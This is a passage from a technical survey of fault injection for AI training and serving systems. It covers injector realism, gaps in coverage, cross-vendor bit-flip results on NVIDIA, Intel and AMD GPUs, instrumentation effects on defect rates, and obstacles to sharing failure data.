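Human judgement can also remove implausible faults. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark of bugs injected into machine-learning code, rates each bug's realism from 1 to 5. Bugs rated 1 are open sabotage with an invented justification in the comments. Those rated 4 or 5 resemble honest mistakes, such as submitting the positions returned by a sorting function when the task required ranks. These ratings measure how plausible a bug is, but not how common it is. According to *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, realism depends not only on the faulty code but also on where it is, what activates it and how the program then fails.

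**Withheld incidents.** Designers could calibrate an injector on the first part of an incident record and check how well it predicts the rest. ByteDance's AEGIS record has 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. If the halves were equally long in GPU-hours, an injector with a constant rate would have predicted 13 again, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would have been about 1%, so the test would reject a constant rate. It could show little else, because five incidents are compatible with any true average from about 2 to 12, and repeated incidents on the same GPU weaken the evidence further. The closest published attempt is the earlier beam study by Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues, which used measurements of single instructions to predict the error rates of complete programs, but tested only transient faults.

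One test of an injector's realism is whether it ranks protections in the same order as real faults do. The best example so far is Zheng and colleagues' comparison of three detection methods, which ranked the same on real defective GPUs and on injected faults. But three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so an injector unrelated to real faults would have a one in six chance of getting the order right. With five methods, the chance would be one in 120.

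Rankings can also fail in ways that affect design decisions. Yang and colleagues protected GPU programs by running every calculation three times and taking a majority vote. This appeared to remove practically all silent corruption under instruction-level injection, but some remained in their hardware simulation. A bit can flip in a cache after the program last uses a value, and the wrong value then goes into the output without any instruction reading it again. In one kernel, the protection slightly reduced vulnerability as measured by instruction-level injection but greatly increased it in the hardware simulation. Because the hardware simulation was their reference and modeled only single-bit flips, the result shows that the two methods disagree, not what a real GPU would do.

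A correct ranking does not prove that the injected faults are realistic. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) tested AI agents that trace wrong figures in a database back to their cause. Some tasks contained injected faults, and others came from real incidents in public code repositories, kept only if the problem appeared before the developers' fix and disappeared after it. Researchers can therefore compare how the models rank on each kind of task. But if the better models were better at both, the rankings would agree even if the two sets had no type of fault in common. Such agreement is less likely among detectors that each look for a particular symptom. For example, a check for NaN and a check for unusually large gradients could easily swap ranks if the mixture of faults changed.

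## Which failures can no current tool inject, and what stands in the way?

In their 2024 survey, Yu and colleagues used 160 papers and code repositories from 2001 to 2024 to compare the failures that AI systems had suffered with the faults that injectors could produce. They made a separate comparison for each of their six layers and listed 57 kinds of failure, 21 of which no tool covered. Developers have since built injectors for most of the uncovered hardware failures, but these tools mainly reproduce error messages and crashes while the hardware keeps working.

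### The gaps in 2024

| Layer | Kinds of failure | Not covered | Examples of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 9 | 2 | Defective code, wrong settings |
| Model | 10 | 0 | |
| Framework | 6 | 4 | Misused functions, slow code |
| Toolkit | 11 | 5 | Faults in NVLink (the direct links between GPUs) and NCCL (NVIDIA's communication library) |
| Platform | 11 | 6 | Jobs competing for one GPU, memory leaks, wrong access rights |
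| Infrastructure | 10 | 4 | Exhausted GPU memory, GPUs lost from the bus, InfiniBand and Ethernet faults |

A GPU is "lost from the bus" when its server can no longer reach it. InfiniBand is a fast type of network that connects the machines in many GPU clusters.

Some of the faults that current tools cannot inject have been common. Yu and colleagues cite a study of deep-learning jobs in which exhausted GPU memory caused 65% of the failures specific to deep learning.

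The comparison shows no gaps in the model layer because researchers already had several tools that deliberately damage a network or its training. One of them, DeepCrime, has 24 ways to do this, such as changing labels or lowering the learning rate. But the comparison has no entry for false or badly reasoned answers, so it doesn't show that injectors could imitate a language model's mistakes.

The comparison also overstates how well tools cover faulty algorithms in frameworks such as PyTorch. It lists eight tools as covering them, but these tools mostly change numbers in tensors or flip bits. Changing a number may imitate the effect of a bug, but it can't test whether engineers would find the bug.

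In their research agenda, Yu and colleagues called for injectors that cover more kinds of fault, including failures specific to language models, and that combine faults in different layers. They also wanted tools that work across frameworks without changes to the source code, and algorithms to choose the faults, a task that mostly relied on experts.

### What tools can inject in late 2026

Several tools inject a report of a fault without causing the fault. In one example from NVIDIA's *Error Injection*, the tester tells the company's GPU monitoring software that a GPU has had to resend data over its PCIe connection 99,999 times. The software then warns that the GPU has exceeded eight such events per minute and advises reconnecting the card, although the card is healthy. AMD's *ECC Error Injection Testing* describes a similar method for memory errors, which tests whether a cluster stops sending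 jobs to a GPU marked as unhealthy. NVIDIA's fault injection demonstration for its monitoring system NVSentinel runs without a GPU.

NVIDIA's *Fault Tolerance Testing* describes a broader injector for Dynamo, software that serves language models on many GPUs. It can exhaust a GPU's memory, overload the GPU with calculations, imitate overheating and write false GPU errors to the system log. It can also cut the connections between parts of the service, but it has permission to do this through general cluster tools such as Chaos Mesh, which probably don't affect RDMA traffic.

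In December 2025, the GitHub contributor nv-oviya (2025) proposed an addition that imitates a GPU that stays broken. It loads a library before the application starts. Whenever the application calls CUDA, for example to reserve GPU memory, the library checks a marker file. If the file indicates that the fault is on, the library returns an error and the application crashes. The file is stored on the server, so the application crashes again if it restarts there but works if it moves to another server. Killing a process can't reproduce this difference. But the GPU still works, and any program that doesn't load the library can use it normally.

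The next table compares the main gaps and agenda items with what these tools and the research injectors can do. "Missing" means that none of these tools or injectors produces the fault, although a private or little-known tool might.

| Failure | Late 2026 | What tools can do | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted GPU memory | Covered | Fill the memory | The leak or workload that filled it |
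| GPU contention | Partly covered | Overload a GPU with calculations | The changing demands of real competing jobs |
| GPU lost from the bus | Partly covered | Return CUDA errors and write false log messages | A GPU that is really unreachable |
| NVLink fault | Partly covered | Report false errors | A slow or broken link |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet fault | Partly covered | Cut connections, delay or drop ordinary packets | An unstable link that disrupts RDMA traffic |
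| NCCL fault | Partly covered | Hang one GPU so that the others time out | Bugs inside NCCL |
| Memory leak on the host | Partly covered | Fill memory or make requests for memory fail | The slow growth of a real leak |
| Defective code or wrong settings | Partly covered | Insert bugs written by people or language models | A general tool that knows which bugs are common |
| A language model's own mistakes | Partly covered | Replace its output with a wrong one | The cause of the mistake |
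| GPU memory freed too early or twice | Missing | | |
| Wrong access rights | Missing | | |
| Faults in different layers that trigger one another | Missing | | |
| A defective circuit that fails only on certain numbers | Missing | | |

The last row is not in the survey, which predates the detailed records of defective GPUs. Fault injectors such as MCP-Injector, which targets the tools that AI agents use, have also appeared for failures outside the survey's six layers.

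Researchers leave out combined faults partly because they give them low priority. LLM-PRISM assumes that at most one permanent hardware defect is active in a run, because two defects should rarely interact at realistic rates and results are easier to interpret with only one. This is sensible for independent chip defects but not for correlated faults, such as a switch failure that disconnects many machines. Dynamo's injector can list several active GPU and network faults, so a tester could start two together, but its documentation describes no way to make an overheated GPU cause a link failure.

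### Injecting the same fault on different vendors' GPUs

Many injectors work with only one framework or one company's chips. LLMFI requires PyTorch and Hugging Face Transformers, and NVBitFI requires an NVIDIA GPU. Aljbab and Barrak apply the same fault schedules to different ways of dividing up training, but the only fault they inject is killing a process.

*BitIR*, published in October 2026, describes a way to compare GPUs from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD. It uses LLVM's intermediate representation, a form of program code that compilers for all three can process. The method has four steps:

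1. Translate the GPU part of a program into this intermediate code.
2. List every place where a bit could flip: the result of an instruction, one of its inputs or a memory address. Match these places across the three vendors' versions of the program.
3. For one place and one bit, add an instruction that flips the bit.
4. Let each vendor's compiler finish the program, run it and compare the output with that of a fault-free run.

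The matching worked for all but 15 of 1,150 places. The researchers then tested every bit at the remaining places in eight small programs, about 141,000 faults for each vendor. Only 10.4% of the faults had the same outcome on all three GPUs. The table shows the results for one program, an iterative calculation called Jacobi.

| Outcome | NVIDIA A100 | Intel Max 1550 | AMD MI250X |
|---|---|---|---|
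| Masked | 45.1% | 84.6% | 1.3% |
| Silent data corruption | 50.1% | 7.6% | 95.1% |
| Crash or hang | 4.8% | 7.8% | 3.6% |

An agreement of 10.4% is hardly better than chance. If the outcomes on the three GPUs were unrelated within each program, the published percentages would still give about 6% agreement. Testing a fault on one vendor's GPU was therefore a poor way to predict its effect on another's.

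The differences may not come from the chips, because the three versions of each program use different programming systems, compilers and supporting software. The researchers deliberately treat all of these as part of the platform. The results therefore show what will happen to a program on a particular machine, but not which company makes the more resilient chip.

BitIR's fault model is also narrower than its results might suggest. The paper describes the faults as transient, but in its printed example the instruction that flips the bit is unconditional, so it runs every time any thread reaches that line. This makes the fault closer to a software bug or a permanent defect than to a particle strike, which would normally affect one calculation.

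Each fault also changes only one bit of a value. The researchers leave multi-bit faults, bursts of errors and complete applications to future work. The added instruction could easily be made to flip several bits, but it is hard to know which ones it should flip. In the NVIDIA chip that Tung and colleagues simulated, the wrong values repeated at intervals that depended on the defective circuit. An AMD chip has different circuits, so the same pattern could be unrealistic there. A portable injector would need a separate set of error signatures for each chip.

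Even so, artificial faults can expose real bugs. During the campaign on the Aurora supercomputer, some runs crashed whole nodes, and the operators traced the crashes to a previously unknown problem in Intel's GPU software. They fixed it before the researchers collected the published Intel results.

### Getting inside closed software and hardware

BitIR has to compile a program from its intermediate code, so it can't inject faults into GPU libraries that companies distribute only as machine code. NVBitFI can handle these libraries because it doesn't need the source. Tsai, one of its developers at NVIDIA, and colleagues describe how it adds its code while the program is running, and only to the kernels under test.

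But *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* reports that existing instruction-level injectors mainly support single transient faults or permanent register faults. The researchers therefore built their own injector for intermittent faults.

Instruction-level tools can't reach some parts of a chip, such as the schedulers. Simulating those parts requires chip designs that manufacturers don't publish, as Chai and colleagues note. NVIDIA's researchers can simulate defects in the company's circuits, but outsiders can't repeat those simulations or run them with data from their own models.

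Combining several operations in one kernel hides even more. Zheng and colleagues wanted to narrow down the search for a faulty GPU by comparing the messages between the subnetworks of mixture-of-experts models, but they couldn't because modern training programs often combine this communication with calculations in the same kernel. The owner of the source code could add an injection point inside the kernel, but this may change the kernel's speed or how the compiler arranges it.

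Higher in the software stack, injection without changes to the source code is now fairly easy. Yu and colleagues classified seven of eight framework injectors as instrumented, meaning they modify the system under test. They suggested changing Python's compiled bytecode instead, or using eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel. Other methods already work, such as nv-oviya's library, which intercepts CUDA calls, and injectors for AI agents, which can alter messages in transit. Linux kernel documentation's *Fault injection capabilities infrastructure* describes built-in options that make memory allocation or disk access fail. One option can make a chosen kernel function return an error, but only if the kernel's developers have marked it as safe for injection.

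These methods save programming work but can still disturb the program. NVBitFI adds instructions to a running kernel, and nv-oviya's library reads a file at every CUDA call it intercepts. Both can slow the program or change the order of events.

### When instrumentation changes the fault

Zheng and colleagues measured how much time it takes to look for corruption during training. They compared fingerprints of the data at three levels of detail:

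| Where they checked | Added running time | What they could locate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between GPUs | 4.3% | The faulty GPU |
| Each layer of the model | 36.6% | The faulty GPU and, in some cases, the kernel |
| Each kernel | 683.9% | The faulty GPU, the kernel and the first wrong tensor |

With checks after every kernel, a job takes 7.8 times as long, so SDCHunter uses them only on suspect GPUs.

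Besides being slow, heavy instrumentation lowered the error rates of two defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the extra code changed the timing inside the chip and so hid the conditions that triggered the defect.

Injected faults usually don't behave this way, because an injector that corrupts 2% of steps does so whether or not a detector is slowing the GPU down. Suppose a real defect also corrupts 2% of steps, but only 0.5% when the detector checks every kernel. The next table shows the chance that the fault appears at least once in the time the GPU normally needs for 100 steps.

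| Situation | Steps completed | Chance that the fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100 | 87% |
| Checks after every kernel, injected fault | about 13 | 23% |
| Checks after every kernel, real defect | about 13 | 6% |

A test with injected faults would make this detector look almost four times as good as it is. The 0.5% figure is only an example, because the size of the effect differs between GPUs and nobody has measured it on more than a few. The effect could also reverse if a detector's extra work heats the chip and makes a defect appear more often.

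To avoid this mistake, testers could first measure the error rates of a few defective GPUs with the detector on and off. They could then make the injected fault rate change in the same way when the detector is turned on or off.

The injector's own code can distort results too, for example by hiding a race condition or making a job time out. Engineers can detect such effects by comparing a normal run with a control run in which the injector is loaded but switched off. nv-oviya's library has a mode for such control runs.

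Checks with less overhead would also help. Zheng and colleagues propose calculating the fingerprints inside the kernels that send data between GPUs, so that this overlaps with the transfer. They expect this to add almost no running time, but have not yet built it.

### Letting a language model choose the faults

Even a small cluster has far more possible faults than anyone can test. With 32 GPUs, 12 kinds of fault and 1,000 training steps, there are 384,000 ways to inject one fault. NVIDIA's *fault-injection-loop* describes an automated campaign at this scale that covers 34 of them. The list, which people chose in advance, has 12 GPU hangs and 6 GPU errors, and the rest are crashes, software hangs and signals that stop a process. All 34 faults occur shortly after the fifth training step, so the default list doesn't test a fault late in training or during recovery from another fault.

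In this campaign, one language model examines the training log and helps decide whether to restart the job. Another is given the injected fault and grades the diagnosis. The engineers then improve the diagnosis software and repeat the failed tests until the software passes every test in two consecutive rounds.

This is a good way to find bugs in the diagnosis software, but the final score will be too high, because engineers who keep correcting a program on the same 34 faults may teach it to recognise little else. To measure how well it handles new faults, they would need a separate set kept aside until the end.

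The diagnosis software could also identify some faults from markers instead of symptoms, if the markers are left in the log it reads. The training program records a marker when it injects a fault. The instructions call for removing these markers from the copy that the grading model receives, but they don't mention removing them from the diagnosis software's log.

Yu and colleagues proposed that language models could turn a written description into a fault configuration. For example, an engineer might write, "One GPU hangs during the backward pass, and a second machine fails while the job restarts." The model would have to choose the GPU, the machine, the steps and the delay, and ask about anything the description left open. The task is mostly translation, and a program can check whether the configuration is valid before it runs.

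Choosing a realistic mixture of faults is harder. A language model can suggest failures that engineers have overlooked, but if it relies on public bug reports, it will probably repeat the bias of MCP-Injector's fault profile. Like a human designer, it needs measured failure rates to get the mixture right.

### Why failure data stays private

Injectors need error signatures from defective chips and incident records from production, but companies publish little of either. Zheng and colleagues point out, for example, that Google uses deterministic replay to find wrong calculations but has not disclosed how.

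Companies seldom say in technical papers why they withhold failure data, but some reasons are easy to guess. A list of defects could embarrass the chip's manufacturer, on whom the company depends for more chips, and purchase contracts may forbid publication. Failure counts can reveal how large a cluster is and how well it runs. Detailed records of the inputs that trigger errors could help an attacker.

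The strongest reason companies don't publish records of defects may be that the most useful records contain their own models. SDCHunter, for instance, needs the exact checkpoint and training data that caused the alarm, and no company would willingly publish these for a commercial model.

The records that do exist are hard to combine. Meta classifies interruptions by cause, whereas ByteDance classifies them by symptom. Even a simple error code can cause confusion: a comment in NVIDIA's Dynamo documentation labels XID 79 as a memory page fault, although the code means that a GPU has fallen off the bus. A common format for silent corruption would need at least the following information:

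| Information | What an injector could do with it |
|---|---|
| GPU model, age and software version | Match the fault to similar hardware |
| Total GPU-hours observed, including healthy GPUs | Set the fault rate |
| Kernel, number format, tensor size and range of input values | Decide when the fault should be active |
| Positions and bits of the wrong values | Reproduce the error signature |
| Time of every known error | Reproduce bursts and wear |
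| Detection method and its added running time | Correct for missed errors |
| Effect on the job and the repair that ended it | Check the injector's predictions and set how long the fault lasts |

Companies could publish most of this without releasing the model. A signature with 10,000 wrong values takes up about 80 kilobytes if each entry contains a four-byte position and a four-byte record of which bits changed. By comparison, one of the models that ByteDance used to test SDCHunter has 150 billion weights, which take up about 300 gigabytes in BF16. If a defect turns a number into zero, the changed bits are exactly the bits that were 1 in the original, so the record reveals the original number. In those cases the company would need to leave out the changed bits, and could record "became zero" instead.

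A signature without the inputs doesn't show what triggers the defect. The company could look for artificial inputs that cause the same error and publish those. This won't always work, since a program that searches for inputs that expose defects missed most of ByteDance's defective GPUs. For some defects, the company may be able to publish only the range of values that caused errors.

Chip manufacturers could also publish signatures from simulated defects. Those signatures would contain no customer data if the inputs were artificial, and they wouldn't have to include the circuit design. But a simulation can't show how often each defect occurs in service, and outsiders would have to trust the manufacturer's choice of defects.

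For the remaining cases, a company could keep a few defective GPUs and run outside researchers' detectors on them. The researchers would submit a program and receive only its results, such as how many defective GPUs it identified and how many false alarms it raised, without seeing the model or the training data. Each test could also measure how the detector changes the GPUs' error rates, which published signatures can't show. The cost would be modest for a company with thousands of GPUs, but the company would have to keep faulty hardware that it normally repairs or returns as soon as possible.
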